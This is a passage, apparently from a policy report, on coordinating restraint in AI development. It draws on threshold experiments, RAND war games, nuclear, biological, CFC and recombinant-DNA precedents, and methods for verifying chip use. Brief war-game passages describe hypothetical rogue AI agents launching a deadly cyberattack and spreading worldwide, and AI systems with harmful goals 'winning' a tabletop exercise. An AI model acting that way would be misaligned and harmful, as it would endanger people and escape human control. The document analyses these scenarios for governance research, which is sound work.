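The same calculation gives a dividing line. If the possible thresholds cover a range of R chips, an expensive chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which exceeds its €1 price when R is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges on both sides of the line:

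| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Result | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15.05 for the chip that reaches the threshold | 8 of 10 groups avoided the loss | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | €1.55 | 4 of 10 groups were certain to avoid it, and the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | €0.80 | No group avoided it | 55% |
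| **135 to 165** | €0.55 | No group avoided it | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | €0.20 | No group avoided it, though one cut the risk to 93% | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment exactly, so they probably come from the same students and shouldn't count as a replication. The results for the three ranges in between are new and support the theory well. Doubling the range from 10 chips to 20 turned frequent success into complete failure.

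### What this means for AI

Nobody knows how capable AI must become before it can cause a catastrophe, and serious opinions vary widely. AI developers are therefore much more like the students who faced a range of 100 to 200 chips than those who knew they needed 150. A developer considering whether to stop a little earlier can see exactly what it would lose, while the effect on the chance of disaster is small and shared with everyone else. Developers could therefore keep racing even if they all agreed that a catastrophe would be terrible.

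This weakens some of the more hopeful results in the previous section. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves because they know where the safety line is. If they could only guess, they would find it harder to agree on when to slow down, and each firm could more easily persuade itself that the line was still some way off.

The experiments also suggest that when people don't know the threshold for disaster, their ambitious pledges are weak evidence of what they will contribute. Students who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did and pledged slightly more, but then contributed about half of what they had pledged. In a questionnaire afterwards, most students who faced a wide range of possible thresholds said they had chosen their proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute.

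Research that narrows the uncertainty should help, though perhaps not gradually. No group reached safety even when the range was narrowed from 100 chips to 20. Students bought more chips as the range narrowed, but in this game a group that stayed below the range got no protection. Their extra effort would matter more if partial restraint also reduced the danger. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warning signs of a tipping point can be wrong, or can come too late for anyone to do much.

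The size of the loss matters as well as the location of the threshold. The experiments varied the loss around a fixed average of €15, and a larger average would move the dividing line. By the formula above, cooperation becomes an equilibrium even with a range of 100 chips once each player stands to lose €95 or more. No one could run that version fairly with students who had €31 each. But a leader who believes that the threat is human extinction, and who cares about it accordingly, may face a loss that large. Such a leader would still have to trust the others, because everyone racing would also remain an equilibrium.

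In the chip game, only the total counts, so one student's generosity can make up for another's stinginess. But if the danger from AI depends on the most capable system, ten careful developers can't make up for one reckless one. Even in the chip game, two groups that knew the threshold failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than that student had pledged.

The students, however, made their purchases once, without seeing what the others did. Developers and governments can watch and respond to one another for years, so they have more chances to punish cheating and build trust. They may also have more to lose from a reputation for breaking promises than students who play anonymously.

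The risk from AI may also rise steadily with capability, with no threshold, but that would probably not make cooperation easier. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews experiments of this kind and reports that players cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

Governments could set their own limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. But exceeding a negotiated limit doesn't by itself cause a disaster, so the limit has none of the deterrent force of the 150-chip threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries create the deterrent themselves, for example by restricting trade with those that stay out of a treaty. Countries then have a reason to join that doesn't depend on estimates of where the danger lies.

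### People in an AI race

Few experiments put people in a simulated AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose payoffs appeared in the first section, reports one in which two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster and pays better, but it may make them lose everything. Players often chose it in every version, even when the maximum risk was 90%.

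Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that a follower races to catch up, as well as Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weak teams take the fewest precautions when they know only their own capability. Once both players in a pair had chosen the unsafe option, they were also more likely to keep choosing it. This would be expected in an assurance game after trust has broken down, but another possible explanation is that some pairs contained two people who liked risk.

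The risk in this experiment fell only on the player who took it. The results show that people will gamble with their own prize to win a race, but not how they behave when the gamble endangers everyone. Shared danger could make them more careful out of concern for others. It could also make them less careful, as Tan argues, because they expect the rival to create the danger anyway.

The participants in the threshold studies were students who could lose at most a few days' spending money. Heads of government and company executives have advisers, time to think and people to answer to. They also have careers, fortunes and national security at stake, which may strengthen both the temptation to race and the fear of disaster. The experiments are good evidence about the direction of an effect, because the researchers changed one thing at a time and paid people according to their choices. But the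 percentages, such as the success rate of eight in ten among groups of Magdeburg students buying chips, shouldn't be carried over to AI.

### Officials in an invented crisis

Unlike most experiments, war games can put experienced officials in a detailed and plausible situation. But the players have no money at stake, the designers write the plot, and there are usually too few runs to compare one version with another. The *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* at RAND, an American policy research organisation, reports that it has held hundreds of simulations about advanced AI.

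*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants played the US president's senior national security advisers at a two-hour meeting. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, including seven who had served at senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

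The meeting begins after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories.

The players' attitude to China depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They recognised that they couldn't prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan and seek close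 cooperation with China at the same time.

This is one of the more encouraging findings about a "warning shot", since it suggests that American officials would consider working with China if they were sure that AI itself was the enemy. But the script gave the players a definite answer after a week. In a real crisis, the evidence might stay ambiguous for months, and the players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. A government that suspected China during those months could act in ways that made later cooperation impossible.

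The cooperation was also an emergency response to AI agents already at large. The players weren't deciding whether to limit the development of more capable AI, which would mean giving up an advantage before any disaster had happened. All of them played on the American side, so the exercise can't show whether China would have accepted an offer to cooperate or believed the American account of the attack. Smith and colleagues also changed the scenario slightly between runs and worked from notes of the discussions, so their results don't establish a rate of cooperation.

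Another RAND scenario, Two Moonshots, comes closer to the problem of restraint. As Girven, who works on the RAND exercises, describes it, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months, while a US company claims that it already has AGI and turns to Washington. In their report *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Players who believed that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

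In the game models, too, a larger prize for the winner makes racing more attractive. The players' disagreement shows how much policy can depend on a definition. Two officials who read the same intelligence reports could recommend opposite policies if one pictured a decisive weapon and the other a useful technology that rivals would soon copy.

RAND has since repeated this kind of exercise on a larger scale. Its *Infinite Potential* report on the Viral Uplift scenario (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

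### Games in which rivals face each other

Other exercises let people play the competing sides. In Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied in 2024, players take the parts of the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. The game can test whether a proposed agreement holds up when a rival has different aims, which a meeting of American advisers cannot do.

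The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, runs a tabletop exercise in which one player acts as the AI systems and draws their goals at random from a set that includes harmful ones. One participant has described two runs. In the first, the US government was unusually capable and unusually worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. The human side won easily. In the second, China was the capable and worried country, and it considered American dominance of AI as unacceptable as extinction. The other human players behaved roughly as the participants expected their real counterparts to. The AI systems won easily, which the participant attributed to China having much less leverage than the United States.

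The comparison suggests that which country wants a pause may matter as much as how strongly it wants one. A pause led by the United States would start with the country that has the most power to enforce it, while China would first have to persuade the United States to stop. Two games can't establish this, but the comparison is useful because the same person saw both.

Neither game provides much evidence about how likely a pause is. In the successful run, the organisers decided in advance that the US government would want a pause and would be good at arranging one. The players tested whether the pause would work if a determined government tried it, under the organisers' assumptions about AI. Those assumptions can also produce surprising results. In another run, according to a different participant, AI systems with harmful goals declined to build more capable successors because they doubted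 they could control them.

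## How past agreements on dangerous technologies fared

Governments and scientists have tried several times to restrain technologies they feared. Writers on AI often cite four cases: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and early genetic engineering. The cases differ in what the parties gave up, who stood to gain by cheating, and how cheating would be detected, and these differences explain much of how each effort turned out.

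### The plan to give up the atomic bomb

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and influential people in its government seriously considered giving them up. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). By March 1946, consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer had given a detailed plan for international control to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal.

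The consultants thought that inspections alone would fail. A uranium mine can supply a power station or a bomb, so an inspector who finds one still has to guess what the government intends. Under their plan, a new United Nations body would own all the uranium and run every activity with a military use, while countries kept their power stations and civilian research. Any mine outside its control would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The UN body would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have a large head start.

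Such a plan would normally have looked naive. Zaidi and Dafoe think it was seriously considered because many people expected the next big war to wipe out whole cities, because the last war had discredited ordinary politics, and because the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for it.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the UN in June 1946, made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that punishment might include atomic attack. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would reveal secrets before the United States had given up much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have walked away partway through without losing much. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order by requiring countries to destroy all atomic bombs,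 which only the United States then had, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would set the penalties for its own violators, and the veto would stay.

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then neither country was negotiating in earnest. Both had continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of bombs in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

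Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks over the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail, including distrust that had been growing since early 1945, so a fairer American offer might have failed too. But the plan's unfairness has become the main lesson people draw for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals won't consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. An American proposal to freeze AI at today's level would invite the same objection from China.

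### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, required much less of the countries that already had the bomb. Five of them kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues, this became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further.

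The superpowers were mainly restraining other countries. A similar deal on AI would have the United States and China prevent everyone else from getting the most capable systems while they continue to develop their own. That would probably be easier to agree on than a pause, but it would do little about the danger from their own models.

In March 1963, when four countries had tested a nuclear weapon, President Kennedy said there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, as Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* records. The history blog Realtime1960s also gives his figure for 1975, from the same news conference.

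| | Kennedy's warning in 1963 | States that had tested a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| **1970** | 10 | 5, and Israel probably had one untested |
| **1975** | 15 or 20 | 6, and Israel probably had one untested |

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the NPT prevented six or eleven others from getting them. Kennedy's estimate of 15 or 20 nuclear states described what might happen if talks on a nuclear test ban failed, and within five months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a partial ban. He also had a reason to make failure sound alarming, because he was arguing for the ban.

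Other forces also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Many countries were protected by an American or Soviet guarantee, and American pressure helped end the weapons programmes of Taiwan and South Korea. Some governments presumably joined the NPT because they had no plans to build a bomb anyway. This selection bias makes treaties look more powerful than they are. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that the bias is real but argues that a treaty can both attract countries already inclined to comply and hold them to it later.

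The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did much less to stop governments that badly wanted a bomb. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme as a member, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it, but they have not agreed on a final document since 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). At the latest conference, in May 2026, negotiators repeatedly weakened the draft, removing a reference to Iran's non-compliance and every expression of concern about North Korea's programme, but still could not adopt it (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Goodman (2026), in *The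 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the failure on a deadlock over Iran and thinks review conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty remains in force but has less authority than before.

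### Limits on what each side could see

The 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout reveals an atmospheric test, so nobody could have cheated for long. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the superpowers left them out of the treaty because they couldn't agree on how many inspections were needed to verify a ban. The superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and all the later ones were underground. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

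Much the same happened with missiles. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, in 1972, the superpowers froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides fitted several. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, concedes in *Cold War to Code War* that the SALT agreements didn't fully succeed in reducing arsenals, but credits them with preparing the way for treaties that did. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at around 70,000 in the mid-1980s and had fallen to 12,241 by January 2025. The end of the Cold War probably contributed as much to this decline as the treaties did. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

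The negotiators set limits only on what they could check, so each side competed in whatever the agreement left out. The same could happen with an AI agreement. If states capped the size of the largest training runs, for example, developers could put more effort into improving algorithms or getting more out of existing models.

Rivals have also made smaller agreements that don't limit a technology. War on the Rocks (2026) counts the new US–China channel for AI incidents among these "confidence-building measures", voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2016 President Obama used the hotline's successor to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures require little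 of either side and can survive very bad relations, but in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the military information it had promised under one of them.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments accepted this weak enforcement partly because many doubted that the weapons were useful. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969. Governments have little reason to spend political effort on catching cheats if cheating brings little advantage.

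Soviet leaders saw an advantage in biological weapons. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, they expanded their programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. The disguise worked because making vaccines and growing germs for weapons take similar equipment and skills. In 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and more than 60 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments discovered the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

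The lack of inspections also meant that the United States had no accepted way to prove it had destroyed its stockpile. Veterans of the Soviet programme have said that they and their superiors assumed the Americans were cheating too. Restraint that nobody can confirm doesn't create the trust that an assurance game depends on. An AI developer that quietly stops training its most capable model has the same problem, because from outside it looks much like one that is training in secret.

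The convention has some value. Most countries have no biological weapons programme as far as anyone knows, and governments that had one usually felt they had to hide it. But attempts to fix the convention's central weakness have failed. Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s on an inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention already obliges states to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, and predicts that governments would struggle to agree on any new obligations today.

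### The treaty that made restraint profitable

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe to handle and widely used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics cleaning. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift upwards and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987, two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They soon agreed to phase them out completely. According to *Lessons for COP30*, the world has now eliminated 98% of the substances that the protocol covers.

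Several things changed the payoffs that seemed to make phasing out CFCs a prisoner's dilemma. Every country shares the ozone layer, so one that kept using CFCs would have had cheap refrigeration while others paid to protect it.

For rich countries, the damage from CFCs was very large compared with the cost of preventing it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would prevent enough skin cancer to be worthwhile for the United States even if no other country followed. The United States, the largest user of CFCs, therefore had little reason to cheat. This corresponds to the case in the first section's example where the loss from disaster is so high that a player holds back whatever its rival does.

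Industry also changed its position. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for a decade, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. CFCs were an ageing product with thin margins, and customers would buy a more expensive substitute only if governments banned CFCs. DuPont also expected the United States to regulate even without a treaty, which would have put it at a disadvantage to foreign producers. Many of the substitutes were not yet on the market when countries signed the protocol, but the expectation of a ban gave companies a reason to develop them.

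Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop trading CFCs with non-members and to discourage exports of the technology for making them. A non-member lost little when few countries belonged, but it lost more of its market as membership grew, so countries had less and less reason to stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of deterrent. Poorer countries also received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to cover their costs. China and India joined soon afterwards.

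The Montreal Protocol began without a procedure for members that broke its rules, and negotiators took several more years to agree on one, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*. The treaty could start without one because incentives already mostly favoured compliance and because CFCs are hard to hide, since they stay in the air for decades and monitoring stations around the world measure them. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. Air samples had exposed illegal production in a large and secretive country after a few years, whereas a secret Soviet weapons programme had lasted for well over a decade.

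The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is the best evidence that states can restrain a valuable technology worldwide. But its members only gave up particular chemicals, and substitutes let them keep products such as refrigerators. A comparable agreement on AI would need a safer product that gave customers most of what they wanted from the dangerous one. Some people think specialised or less autonomous systems could be that product. If much of the profit and military value comes from the same general capabilities that make AI dangerous, developers would have no equivalent of the substitutes that chemical makers such as DuPont switched to.

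### When researchers stopped themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some worried that this would create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

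The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, roughly 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab, and a few experiments remained off limits. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

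A scientist who broke the moratorium to beat rivals to a discovery would have had to publish it to get credit, which would have exposed the breach. Few laboratories had the necessary skills. Most of their leaders knew one another, and the laboratories relied on a small number of public funders. An AI company, by contrast, can profit from a model without announcing it, for instance by using it to write code or do research.

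The commercial stakes were also small in 1974. Genentech, the first company built on the new technique, was not founded until 1976. By 1977, competition had begun to weaken compliance with the rules. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work.

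Physicists had tried something similar in 1939 with much less success. Leó Szilárd, who saw that nuclear fission might lead to a bomb, asked colleagues to keep their findings secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined and published, and others then saw little point in holding back. Hatz cites a study by Grace, who judged Szilárd's efforts a limited or ambiguous success at best, though they probably helped prepare the way for wartime censorship. Szilárd wanted indefinite silence on the eve of a war from people whose governments might soon need the weapon, whereas Berg asked for a pause of a few months in peacetime, on experiments with no obvious military use.

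Asilomar shows that researchers can organise a short pause before any accident has happened. The recombinant DNA experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg's committee had feared, so the episode isn't evidence that a pause prevents a catastrophe.

### Do treaties usually work?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records for evidence from across international law and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine their results, which covered 53 treaties.

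Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. A few may have done harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, cites studies that linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. It suggests that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

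The team also examined complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement as ways of holding countries to their promises. Outside trade and finance treaties, the first three made no detectable difference, and enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility that a court, committee or other authority imposes a specific consequence, such as a fine or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it, perhaps because a country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs.

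The finding on transparency may not apply to an AI treaty. If it does, it is a problem for the treaty's advocates, who put much of their hope in verification. Governments usually lose nothing when inspectors report that another government mistreats its own citizens, and they usually don't respond. But if inspectors report that a rival is building forbidden weapons, the other side can start building them too. Detecting a violation of an arms agreement therefore makes it possible to punish it, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. For the same reason, an AI agreement probably needs a planned response to violations as well as a way to detect them.

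Negotiations among fewer countries produced better results, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than five or so as more effective. This is encouraging for an AI agreement, since one between the United States and China would cover the two leading powers. But one of his explanations is that small groups may already think alike, which is less encouraging for those two countries.

Studies found the largest effects when they measured from signing, much smaller ones from ratification, and none from the day a treaty took legal force, according to Hoffman's summary in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The research team thinks the publicity and personal contacts during negotiations change behaviour more than the law does. Governments may instead sign after they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty does not cause the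 change.

The study doesn't establish that an AI treaty would fail. It covered only treaties between more than two countries, so it left out SALT, New START and every other agreement solely between Washington and Moscow, which are among the closest precedents. An average effect of zero is also possible when some treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, succeed and others fail. To compare results as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted them all into a common statistical score. That score can show whether an effect stands out from chance, but it doesn't give more weight to a treaty that prevents a war than to one that speeds up customs checks. Poirier and Hoffman also say that researchers have studied some of these treaties too little to tell whether they work.

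The study also can't show that adding enforcement would make a weak treaty effective. Countries choose which treaties to make enforceable, and they may do so mainly where they already intend to comply. The study also rests on less evidence than some accounts suggest. *Lessons for COP30* says it analyzed 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties that exist.

### How closely AI resembles the earlier cases

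The cases look quite different from one another once their main features are side by side, and AI doesn't match any of them well.

| | Who had to agree | Could outsiders see a violation? | Commercial value of what they gave up | Harm visible before the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | Two superpowers | Not reliably before a test | Unclear at the time | Yes, in Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
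| **NPT** | Nearly every state | Partly, through inspections and tests | Small, since members kept civilian nuclear power | Yes |
| **Biological weapons** | Mainly a few states with programmes | Hardly at all | Almost none | Little from modern weapons |
| **CFCs** | A few large producers, then every state | Yes, in the air | Large, but substitutes followed | A hole in the ozone layer, reported in 1985 |
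| **DNA experiments** | A small community of scientists | Yes, once they published | Small in 1974 | None |
| **AI** | A handful of companies and at least two states | Disputed | Very large | Serious incidents, but no catastrophe |

The number of parties is the feature of AI most favourable to an agreement, and its commercial value is probably the least favourable. In the four cases, no government or company permanently gave up anything as profitable as the most capable AI without a substitute. Zaidi and Dafoe stress that governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies lead in AI and may continue regardless of what governments do.

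Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much a country gains by having more. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, another thousand add little to its security, so it gives up little by agreeing to a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. If each improvement in AI continues to bring an advantage, both sides will still have a lot to lose by holding back, however advanced their systems become.

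AI is also developing faster than most of the earlier technologies did. The first test ban came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs. Only the biologists acted within a year or two, and they could do it with a letter. An AI agreement that took as long as the NPT would come long after the systems it was meant to limit had been built.

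The record is mixed on whether visible harm makes agreement possible. Fear after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki put the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy on the agenda, but distrust between the superpowers defeated it. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments before anyone had been hurt. The ozone hole alarmed the public before the Montreal Protocol negotiations ended, but scientists had not yet confirmed its cause when countries signed.

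Some of the differences favour agreement on AI. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and had fewer directly opposed interests. Their judgement about interests looks less secure now.

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fits AI poorly. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons because of some feature that AI lacks, knowing this can stop people from copying it. For example, bans on nuclear tests worked best where violations were obvious to the whole world, so anyone who proposes a similar ban on dangerous AI training has to explain what would reveal violations in place of fallout. History can also widen the range of ideas that officials will discuss. A proposal to put AI under international control can seem less eccentric because the American government once offered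 to do the same with the bomb.

### Why these cases can't supply a success rate

An estimate of an AI agreement's chance of working, based on how many of these efforts succeeded, depends on what counts as success. There were five efforts if the Baruch Plan and the NPT are counted separately, and four of them produced an agreement, a rate of 80%. If success means that the agreement removed most of a serious danger, only the Montreal Protocol clearly qualifies, and the rate falls to 20%. The Biological Weapons Convention counts as a success only under the first definition.

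Even if everyone agreed that three of the five had succeeded, that would be weak evidence of how often such agreements succeed. If the five were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. But they are far from random, because writers pick these cases for being dramatic and well documented. They could have picked others, such as the ban on chemical weapons or the long failure to cut greenhouse gases. Such lists also rarely include technologies that countries developed without anyone attempting an agreement, which makes the record look better than it is.

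Past agreements aren't independent cases. The same two superpowers dominated the nuclear and biological negotiations, and each agreement shaped later ones. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear period as a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying the decisions within it more than the final result. In December 1945, for example, the State Department adopted a plan that let the two sides start each stage before finishing the previous one, but six months later Baruch put the survey of Soviet resources first.

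## Whether an agreement to limit AI could be checked

Cold War negotiators could limit missile launchers because each side could count the other's by satellite. The nearest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and only a few companies can make them. Most proposals for checking an AI agreement therefore start with the chips and then try to establish how they were used.

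Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They break the task down into what amounts to four questions:

- Does the country have data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it hasn't declared?
- Does the declared work account for everything its known data centres did?
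- Did that work really produce the models and outputs the developer says it did?
- Do those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the terms of the agreement?

An inspector who could answer only the last question might be testing a model that wasn't the developer's best.

### Finding the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and monitor how their owners use them.

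To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work, tips from insiders and inspections of suspicious sites. New chips should be easier to track because so few factories make them. Tracking will get harder if more countries learn to make them, which is one reason Scher and colleagues don't want to wait.

The draft agreement would ban any collection of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the largest training run that the draft allows, while 10,000 would take a little over a day. The rule can therefore cover the sites that matter most without affecting most small users.

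### Working out what the chips did

The same data centre can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so counting its chips doesn't show whether it is breaking a limit on training. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out.

The chips themselves could record their activity. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but they would have to trust the company that made the chips, and owners might have to replace older chips that aren't secure enough.

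Inspectors could instead attach a device that intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with what the developer declared. Both sides would vet the device beforehand. Some versions could be added to existing data centres, though the strongest would need new hardware around the chips.

The remaining option works like a financial audit. Inspectors use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a data centre did. They then re-run a sample of the jobs the developer declared on separate computers that both sides trust, and check that the declared jobs add up to the estimated total. If the sensors indicate 100 units of computing and the declared jobs account for only 70, the developer has to explain the other 30.

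Each of these methods could expose a developer's models, data and code to a rival. Baker and colleagues therefore want equipment that can confirm a declaration without revealing the underlying material. A country might still refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a sign of cheating, as in nuclear inspections, and an agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

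### Relying on people

Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence work can help answer all four questions, and none requires new technology. But nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to keep a secret.

Large projects should be harder to hide. If each person on a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 99% with 500 people but only 18% with 20. Training a frontier model takes a lot of people, which helps inspectors. But the chances may not be independent, because fear and loyalty can keep a whole workforce quiet at once. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade despite its huge staff.

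| Method | What it could detect | Readiness | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Locating data centres** | Large undeclared sites | Intelligence agencies can start now | Where a country's computing power is |
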